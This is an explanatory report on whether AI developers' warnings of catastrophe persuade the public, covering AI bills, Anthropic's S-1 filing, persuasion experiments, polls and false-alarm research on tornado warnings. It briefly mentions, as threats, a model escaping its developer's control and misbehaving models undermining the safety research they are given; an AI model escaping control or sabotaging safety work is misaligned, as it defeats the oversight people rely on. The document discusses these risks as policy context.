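The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic opposed the original version. After lawmakers weakened the bill, the company wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not endorse it. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

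Three companies whose leaders had all warned of catastrophe took three different positions on a bill about catastrophic risks. Their disagreement is hard to reconcile with a joint plan, or with the idea that executives who fear the worst will accept any reasonable rule.

Anthropic did support SB 53 the following year. Anthropic (2025) said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not policymakers in Washington agreed. Lansing calls SB 53 far weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

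In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would inspect the companies and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

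The catastrophes that Amodei describes would far exceed the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people, but a government would struggle to prove in court that they were "imminent", because people who warn about AI have trouble saying when the harm will come. A rule like this could work against a model that helps people make a virus today, but it would be much weaker against the gradual loss of control that company staff say they fear most.

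The companies could also pay their own evaluators, but making the payment independent of the results might not be enough to keep the evaluators impartial. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products. The fee didn't depend on the grade, but a bank that disliked its grade could take its next product to another agency.

Advocates of AI safety were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and says it would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. He reads it as a victory of business interests over safety. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) reports that the company was on the defensive. A spokesperson answered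 that the bill contained sensible policies that Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers since June.

The draft is the best evidence for a charge of regulatory capture, but that charge is nearly the opposite of the one Sacks made. He said Anthropic was frightening governments into heavy regulation, whereas Hashim objects that it wants too little regulation. The draft also fits Karpf's prediction quite well, since the company wrote rules for itself and asked the government to adopt them.

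Political donations show how divided the industry is over regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money to become one of the main funders of Leading the Future, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This political committee, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, opposes strict state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe as OpenAI does, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who, like Bores, want safeguards on AI.

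Some of the industry's money and influence also goes into persuading people that the warnings are fake. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that followed Coxon's resignation and targeted people who warn about AI. The attackers called AI safety a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation perhaps run for big technology companies. Johnston finds that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread this story, and that it has won over several politicians. He grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. If the public does stop believing in the danger, the cause may be not only false alarms but also the efforts of some people in the industry to discredit the warnings.

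### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first tell buyers about the risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, commits the company to balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic states in its list of risks that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

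Securities law makes this statement different from an essay or an interview. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so lawyers tend to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. The sentence shows that Anthropic takes the concern seriously enough to disclose it, but not that the company thinks a catastrophe is likely. Lansing suggests that the coming disclosure left Amodei little choice but to agree with Coxon in September, because he could hardly deny in public what he was about to tell investors. The disclosure may have affected when he spoke, but he had been saying similar things for years.

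*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Much of the section covers ordinary business problems, such as paying for computers that customers may not need. But some passages would be strange in any other company's filing. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work.

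Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the extinction risk very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's filing mentions the risk only briefly and impersonally, and plays it down to sound like a normal company. In the sentence about existential risk, Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised" by people inside the company and by outside researchers, regulators and others, but not how likely any of them think the catastrophe is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan. He has therefore been more alarming in public than his company was when it asked investors for money. This is difficult to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are advertising, since the filing would be the natural place to use them as a sales pitch to investors.

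The filing does help the case of people who doubt that Anthropic will act on its warnings. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that this same process could outrun human control. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accuses the company of warning about the process in public while boasting of it privately to investors as a competitive advantage. But the plan isn't private if Anthropic put it in a public prospectus.

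The company also lists ways its politics could hurt its business. Lansing quotes its admission that the rules it supports could slow its growth, even relative to competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas, but expects to keep speaking out. These harms are only possible, and companies are supposed to include them in a list of risks. The dispute with the Pentagon, however, has already happened. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up business on principle, though the principle concerned what governments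 do with AI, not the risk of extinction.

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. Amodei rang the opening bell and said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. However, Mowshowitz had found that in the filing Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Direct Message News reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of shares and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warning clearly didn't scare them off, but the company's growth is a simpler explanation for their buying than the warning. The company had just taken in $16.8 billion in three months, 45% more than in the three months before.

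## How do people judge a warning from someone who may profit by it?

Few people who hear a developer's warning will read the company's prospectus or look up what it lobbied for, so most guess at the speaker's motive from what little they know. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the mid-twentieth century and have mostly found that suspicion makes a message less persuasive but seldom makes it backfire.

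### Arguing against one's own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, reports a well-known experiment on suspected motives. People read a newspaper interview about how strict the courts should be. The speaker was either Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted criminal, or a respected public official. Each called for stricter courts in one version and more lenient ones in another.

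When the criminal asked for leniency, he failed to persuade his readers, who moved slightly towards strictness. When he asked for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. His record was just as bad in both versions, but he had no selfish reason to want stricter courts, since he might well face a judge again.

The slight move towards strictness is a true backfire, so backfires can happen. But this one was small, and it required a speaker whom readers had good reason to dislike as well as distrust.

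*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a later experiment, which Wood had carried out with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, that separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. Students read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A quick change might ruin the company, and a gradual one might permanently pollute the river. The students had no firm view at the start. They then read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmental side in every version. The experimenters varied what students knew about his past, which tied him either to industry or to environmental groups. They also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

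The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer's position was unexpected, for instance when he had an industrial past or was addressing company workers. If his position matched his background, students thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he said what his audience wanted to hear, students thought he was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. Both biases made him less persuasive.

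Karpf in effect accuses AI company staff of a knowledge bias (their beliefs are skewed), while Jones suspects their executives of a reporting bias (they misrepresent what they believe). Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's resignation, addresses only Jones's suspicion.

Wood then tested the idea on a subject people already had opinions about. She had 288 female psychology students read two interviews with a student called Jim. In the first, he strongly supported or opposed unlimited free speech. In the second, he always took the opposite view to the reader's on restricting pornography on campus. A control group learned nothing about Jim's opinions on free speech.

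Readers moved further towards Jim's view when it didn't fit his background, for example when he was a champion of free speech who wanted restrictions. The effect was modest, and the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The comparison with the control group, which knew nothing about Jim's leanings, is more useful for judging whether warnings backfire. Jim was not measurably less persuasive when his view was predictable than he was with that group. Wood also cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a predictable speaker lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they had no expectations about.

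These experiments used students, short texts and topics that were often unimportant to the readers. Wood's students remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. She thinks they took the surprise as a good enough reason to believe him and paid less attention to what he said. In an earlier experiment on venereal disease and the job market for graduates, people remembered more of a surprising speaker's arguments. Wood suggests this was because they cared more about those topics. If people care as much about AI, a surprising warning may get them to examine the arguments.

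### What distrusted speakers can still achieve

Even a source people distrust can shift their opinions slightly. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. For some students, they credited an article to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and for others they credited the same article to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Straight afterwards, a net 23% of opinions had moved towards the article's conclusion when students trusted the source, and about 7% when they didn't.

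Four weeks later the figures were about 12% and 14%. The students seemed to have remembered the content but forgotten its connection with the source. Psychologists call this kind of delayed gain a sleeper effect. They have found it reliably only in some circumstances, and it requires a strong message and a reason for doubt that fades from memory. News reports about AI warnings usually name the company each time, which reminds listeners why they might doubt the speaker.

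The listener's existing opinion also matters. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found in two experiments that high credibility could help a speaker, hinder him or make no difference. A less credible speaker can do better than a more credible one among people who already lean towards his view, apparently because they feel that their side needs help and think up their own arguments. An executive whom people distrust might therefore do least harm to support for regulation among people who already favour it. He would do worse among its opponents, whom he needs to persuade.

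### A confession or an advertisement

If listeners think a chief executive could lose customers or attract regulators by saying that his product could kill everyone, he resembles the criminal who asks for stricter courts. If they think the warning attracts investors, he resembles the criminal who asks for leniency. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same warning because they disagree about what is good for AI companies.

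A company's request for regulation likewise sounds like an admission against interest to people who assume that companies hate rules, but like an attempt to keep out competitors to people who have heard of regulatory capture. Walster's readers didn't have this difficulty, because they didn't need to understand markets to see why a criminal would want lenient judges.

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors take Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, while the general public concludes from them that the whole industry is unsafe. Gioino compares this with airlines, which by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements because any of these might make people think of a crash.

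Anthropic did nearly the reverse in a television advertisement. It opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said that when he first saw it, "i thought this was satire".

Amodei disagrees with this kind of criticism. According to Gioino, he wrote on X that neither his warnings nor those of other chief executives had caused the public's low opinion of AI. He blamed the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. Neither he nor Gioino offers a test that could distinguish between the two explanations. But Gioino's account, if correct, counts against the view that the public has stopped believing the warnings, because it holds that people have absorbed the danger so well that they now associate it with every AI company, including the one that presents itself as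 careful.

Some people also judge the warnings by what the speakers do. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted two of Elon Musk's warnings, including one that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. The firm describes its method in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) as a cross between a focus group and a national poll, and collected answers between 23 March and 3 April. The warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it.

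That contradiction can count against his honesty, because people might expect a man who believed his own warning to stop. It can also count against his judgement or self-control without weakening the warning. A heavy smoker who tells his children that cigarettes kill is inconsistent, but they would be wrong to conclude that cigarettes are safe.

### How much should suspicion matter?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change a listener's belief in the danger:

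belief after = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is how likely the listener thought the danger was before the warning, *h* is the chance that the speaker would warn if the danger were real, and *f* is the chance that the speaker would warn if it were not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that executives would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were imaginary. After a warning, the listener's estimate should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If the listener thinks the profit motive would lead executives to warn of an imaginary danger 90% of the time too, the estimate should stay at 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.81), or 10%, so the warning gives no reason to believe in the danger more or less than before.

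The table shows how the result depends on the listener's view of the speaker. The listener starts at 10% in every row.

| What the listener assumes about the executives | *h* | *f* | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They seldom warn about harmless products | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| There is an even chance that profit would make them warn anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| They would warn whether or not the danger was real | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
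| They would usually hide a real danger and boast about an imaginary one | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% |

Belief should fall below its starting point only if *f* is larger than *h*, as in the last row. This view has some basis, since tobacco companies played down a real danger for decades. Some people also argue that the executives would stop building AI if they truly believed in the danger, which is another reason to think *h* is low.

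But anyone who takes warnings as a sign of safety must also take silence as a sign of danger. A listener with the numbers in the last row should raise their belief from 10% to 44% if the executives say nothing. Probably very few people who dismiss the warnings would become more frightened if the warnings stopped. Most of them seem closer to the third row, where neither a warning nor silence is evidence either way.

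Even honest people can have a high *f*, because it also includes the chance that they warn by mistake, as Karpf thinks company staff do.

A second warning adds less when the speaker shares the first speaker's motives or mistakes. In the first example, a warning from another executive with entirely independent reasons should raise the listener's belief from 25% to 50%. If the second executive is only repeating the first, or would have wanted the same publicity, the listener should stay near 25%. So the fact that Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed with Amodei in September 2026 should persuade a suspicious listener much less than the same number of independent warnings would.

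The timing of the suspicion also matters. Suppose someone heard a warning in 2023, took it at face value and raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25%. Three years later, they decide that the executives would have said the same thing anyway, and go back to 10%. A pollster who began asking in 2024 would record a large fall in belief and might well call it a backfire, although the person had only returned to their original estimate.

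Real listeners don't make these calculations, and the readers who moved away from the criminal's request may have moved further than the rule justifies. The rule is still a useful standard of comparison. Under it, distrust of the speaker alone can explain why a warning fails, but not why it would make people feel safer.

### The tobacco companies' advertisements

American tobacco companies warned the public about their own product before AI companies did. In the late 1990s, they began running television advertisements against teenage smoking. Some were aimed at teenagers, and others at parents, who were told to talk to their children.

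The companies had much to gain from looking responsible. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025) cites internal industry documents that show the campaigns were mainly public relations. Philip Morris had a plan called Project Sunrise to repair its image and avoid regulation. The companies tracked media coverage and their own reputation but never checked whether fewer teenagers smoked.

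In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) used television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how many of these advertisements an average teenager in each market had seen. They compared the estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students between 1999 and 2002, adjusting for differences in the students, where they lived, local tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertisements.

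The advertisements aimed at teenagers had little relation to what teenagers thought or did about smoking. The ones aimed at parents were linked to more smoking among students in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly 15 to 18 years old. With each additional viewing in the four months before the survey, the odds that a student had smoked in the past 30 days were 12% higher, as were the odds of intending to smoke. If 20 in every 100 students would otherwise have smoked, 12% higher odds would make it about 22. Students were also less inclined to see smoking as harmful with each additional viewing.

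This looks like a backfire, but suspicion of the tobacco companies does not explain it very well. The industry also paid for the advertisements aimed at teenagers, so if suspicion had caused the harm, those should have done harm too. The cause is more likely something about the advertisements aimed at parents. Teenagers may have disliked watching a stranger tell their parents to lecture them. Wakefield and colleagues also compared markets without assigning the advertisements at random, so some unmeasured difference between the markets may have contributed.

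*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed 16,327 teenagers in seven communities who completed all three rounds of a survey between 2000 and 2002. Those who remembered seeing more of Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to say later that they would smoke soon. They were not significantly more likely to have started smoking, and their beliefs about tobacco had not changed significantly.

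A rival campaign called "truth", run by a non-profit foundation, told teenagers how the tobacco industry had marketed cigarettes and hidden their harm to health. In a study of the campaign, teenagers who remembered more of it held stronger anti-smoking beliefs and were less likely to start smoking. One of the study's four authors worked for the foundation, and teenagers who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to the campaign. Still, the campaign deliberately taught teenagers to distrust the companies, and there is no sign that this distrust made them indifferent to the danger of cigarettes.

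A randomised experiment gives better evidence on whether a warning backfires because of its sponsor. In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues showed Californian high school students anti-smoking advertisements from tobacco companies, anti-smoking advertisements from a non-profit foundation, or advertisements about drunk driving. The students rated the companies' advertisements less favourably than the foundation's, but intentions to smoke did not differ between the groups, so the companies' advertisements had not backfired. Students who saw them did, however, have a better opinion of tobacco companies afterwards.

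The tobacco advertisements are only loosely comparable to AI executives' warnings. The advertisements avoided describing what smoking does, whereas AI executives talk openly about the worst outcome they can imagine. The tobacco companies also wanted teenagers to refuse cigarettes, a private choice, and hoped to avoid regulation. A closer match would be a tobacco executive in 1960 announcing that cigarettes might kill millions of people and asking Congress to slow the industry down. People would probably have found that hard to ignore, however little they trusted him.

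### What Americans think of the companies

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but only about a quarter think the leaders' warnings of danger to humanity are a marketing stunt. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes that figure, 26%, from a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, just after Coxon resigned. The other 74% may include people who were unsure or suspected a different motive, as well as those who thought the leaders were honest.

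Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

These two polls asked different people different questions, so they can only be compared roughly. But even if everyone who suspected a stunt also distrusted the leaders, nearly half of Americans would still distrust the leaders without having called the warnings a stunt. People have many other reasons to distrust these executives, such as the threat to jobs, that don't require thinking the danger is invented.

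The longest series of polls on trust gives little support for the idea that the warnings themselves have reduced trust. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 or 2024. Trust therefore rose for two years after company leaders signed the extinction statement, and further warnings were frequent for most of that time.

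The recent fall was steepest among adults under 30, whose trust dropped from 30% to 20% in a year. The share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. They had also become much more worried about jobs, which may be a simpler explanation than fatigue with talk of extinction. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so respondents could have been thinking of a bank that uses a chatbot rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. The survey also came before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show their effect.

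None of these polls measures opinions of honesty and judgement separately. A person may think that an executive is honest about the danger but is a poor judge of it and should not be in charge of it. A question about "trust" combines these three opinions into one answer.

### Does distrust reduce demand for rules?

Distrust of AI companies can make people want regulation just as easily as it can make them lose interest in it. Someone who thinks a restaurant owner would lie about his kitchen will probably want more inspections. The critics argue that people who distrust the companies stop believing in the danger and so lose interest in regulation.

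In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders in the same poll, a majority of at least 60% must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the requirement. This overlap can't show that one view causes the other.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined the connection in more detail in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, the months around the extinction statement. They measured trust in AI companies by combining three questions: how far people trusted the companies, whether people thought the creators of large language models put safety ahead of profit, and whether people thought the creators of an AI could control all its present and future versions. They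 also measured how dangerous people thought AI was, and whether people wanted to slow its development or ban some advanced kinds.

People who trusted the companies less wanted more regulation. The researchers compared people who were similar in age, sex, income, politics and other respects, and who had similar trust in government and in AI systems. Among them, those whose trust in the companies was one standard deviation lower had 0.27 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.11 more for bans. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average person and someone more trusting than five in six people.

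In the same study, people who distrusted the companies also tended to think AI was more dangerous, with a correlation of −0.39 between trust and perceived risk. If distrust usually led people to dismiss the danger, this correlation should be positive. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk, the link between trust in the companies and support for a slowdown shrank by about half, and the link with support for bans disappeared. This fits the idea that people who distrust the companies want bans because they see more danger.

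Part of the correlation comes from how the survey measured distrust. The researchers counted doubt that developers can control their AI as distrust of the companies, but that doubt is close to a belief that AI is dangerous. A question about honesty alone might have produced a weaker correlation. The survey also dates from 2023, when the public had heard far fewer warnings.

The study is correlational, as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge. People may distrust the companies because they already fear AI, or a general dislike of new technology may produce the distrust, the fear and the wish for rules. But researchers have found the same pattern in other industries. In studies of fuel that Bullock and colleagues cite, people who distrusted the industry were also more in favour of regulating it. Distrust of AI companies therefore probably doesn't make people want fewer rules.

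However, among people with the same trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more supported both slowdowns and bans more strongly. When trust in government was one standard deviation lower, support was 0.23 lower for a slowdown and 0.20 lower for bans. The researchers' measure of trust also included whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the link was less than half as strong.

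So the effect on support for regulation depends on whom people blame. People who conclude from the warnings that AI companies are dishonest have a reason to want an outside regulator, but those who suspect regulatory capture may conclude that the regulator will be dishonest too. Treating the 2023 survey's figures as causal is a strong assumption, but if we do, an equal loss of trust in companies and government would leave support for a slowdown almost unchanged and slightly reduce support for bans. Accusing the companies of writing their own rules could therefore weaken support for regulation more than accusing them of using the warnings as advertising.

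## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

People sometimes heed warnings less after false alarms, but the effect is usually modest, and some field studies don't find it. In at least one case, people lost trust in the officials who gave the warning but still feared the hazard. Nearly all of this research concerns storms and laboratory alarms, and only a few cases involve people who were asked to support a policy rather than take shelter.

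The people issuing warnings in these studies are mostly forecasters and public officials, who earn nothing extra by doing so. This makes it easier to see how a record of false alarms affects an audience that doesn't suspect the speaker of trying to sell something.

### Electric shocks and faulty alarms

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the founding laboratory work, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would get an electric shock, gave them a series of warnings, cancelled the shock and then threatened them again. After the false alarm, they reacted less strongly to the next threat, as measured by bodily signs of fear such as heart rate. Hess and Breznitz had already used heart rate this way in *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, with 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock they couldn't avoid.

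In some of Breznitz's experiments, participants could also protect themselves. They received three warnings in a row and had three minutes to act, and most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. If people treat public warnings the same way, the first one they hear may matter more than later ones. But how people act in the three minutes before a shock is a poor guide to how they respond to several years of news about AI.

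Later researchers studied people who work with alarms, such as pilots and factory operators. Designers usually set these alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, so most alerts are false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to pick out faulty products with the help of an alarm. One version of the alarm was right 90% of the time and clearly better at the task than the students. They relied on it too little and trusted it no more than they trusted themselves. Students who were told after each decision whether they had been right trusted this alarm more, used it more and made better decisions.

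False alarms can weaken people's response to warnings without eliminating it. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite driving-simulator studies in which people braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even when its false-alarm rate was above 20%. People who have heard many false alarms can therefore still be safer than people who have heard no warnings at all.

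### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both storms turned and came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts, Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach, at the entrances to large shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

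More people left home for Hurricane Fran (60%) than for Hurricane Bertha (42%), even though Bertha had been a false alarm. About three-quarters did the same thing both times. When asked what they would do next time, 21% said they would stay. Only a few of these mentioned the recent misses, and most had stayed for both storms anyway. More of them said they would stay because they thought their house was safe.

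Dow concludes that crying wolf played only a minor role. Comparing the two storms is weak evidence for this, because Fran was stronger. Perhaps 70% would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened. Residents' stated reasons are better evidence, though people don't always know why they do things.

Dow reports, however, that officials lost significant credibility, to the point that residents did not find their advice reliable or relevant. Between 6% and 8% named the governor's office as their most reliable source, while 15–18% named the Weather Channel. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. All the interviews took place after the second storm, so they can't show exactly how much credibility the officials lost or when. But these residents had not become indifferent to hurricanes, since they watched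 the storm's track on television and decided for themselves what to do.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are better for studying false alarms because so many of them are false. After about three in four warnings in the United States, no tornado occurs in the warned area during the warned period. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from county to county.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings had been false alarms. After adjusting for the tornado's strength and other influences, they found that a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more when an area's share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This is the most worrying result in the field, but it is indirect, because the researchers counted casualties and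 did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey about tornado warnings. People who thought the warning system made many mistakes trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less inclined to act on a future warning. The survey measured intentions, and people may behave differently during a real warning. Tornadoes that arrived without a warning also reduced trust, so a forecaster who withholds warnings to avoid false alarms risks losing trust too.

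For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 severe storms and asked whether they had actually done anything to protect themselves. For each ten-point rise in the county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that someone had acted were about 18% lower. If 60 in every 100 people would otherwise have acted, about 55 would do so after a ten-point rise. The researchers believed this was the first direct statistical link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but urged significant caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried took part.

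Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states and matched each person to their county's warning record. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning. They gave fewer false alarms as a result, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that cutting false alarms still had merit. If Lim and colleagues are right, forecasters may have gained little in return for the extra misses.

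### Why the results conflict

Most people have little idea how often the warnings they receive are false. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed guessed, on average, that 39% of warnings were false, when the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual figures. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false.

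Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but their impression of it did not. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action. A likely explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Both results make a simple cry-wolf explanation hard to believe, since it predicts that people who think false alarms are common will be less likely to act. However, Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) did find less sheltering among those people.

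People could learn from false alarms without counting them, as they get used to a noise without knowing how often they have heard it. Or the counties with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. The study by Lim and colleagues also had less chance of finding an effect, because most of its counties had very high false alarm ratios. For 30% of the participants, every tornado warning in five years had been false.

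The studies also measure different things, such as deaths, what people intend to do, and what they remember doing. Respondents don't agree on what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of these respondents talked about being lied to. About 7% thought of a siren test or a faulty siren. A few said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

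That disagreement matters for AI because people who think the developers gave a reasonable warning about an uncertain danger will judge a decade without a catastrophe differently from people who think the developers made the danger up.

False alarms don't necessarily make people angry either. Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt during a tornado warning and after no tornado came. Relief rose by 1.6 points on a five-point scale and gratitude by 1.4, while anger and contempt did not change. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, 44% said they would be more critical of later warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. A person could easily give all three answers, and would then be checking the warning before acting rather than ignoring it.

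Checking whether a warning is real can be dangerous when there is little time. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, the dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusts it and would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, though "waiting is probably not the right decision". A voter deciding whether to support an AI law has plenty of time to check developers' warnings and would lose little by doing so.

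### Forecasts with and without probabilities

An experiment can remove the differences between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to look after a town's roads in winter. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation, then decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a large penalty if they froze.

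The researchers varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a moderate cry-wolf effect among the 354 students. They trusted and followed the advice less when 68% of its warnings were false than when 64% were. Reducing false alarms below the usual level did not reliably make students follow the advice more. Telling them the chance of a freeze helped much more, as they then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

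A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of a freeze loses less credibility if the night is mild than one who said the roads would freeze. Most of the developers' warnings about AI don't include a probability.

### How many false alarms are too many?

A simple model shows how fast trust should fall if people do keep count. Suppose that a listener credits a source with some number of hits (warnings that came true) and misses (false alarms), and takes the share of hits as the chance that the next warning is true:

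trust = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

A listener who starts with 5 correct warnings and 5 false alarms has a trust level of 0.5 in the source. If five more false alarms follow, trust falls to 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. If forty follow instead, it falls to 5 ÷ 50, or 0.10.

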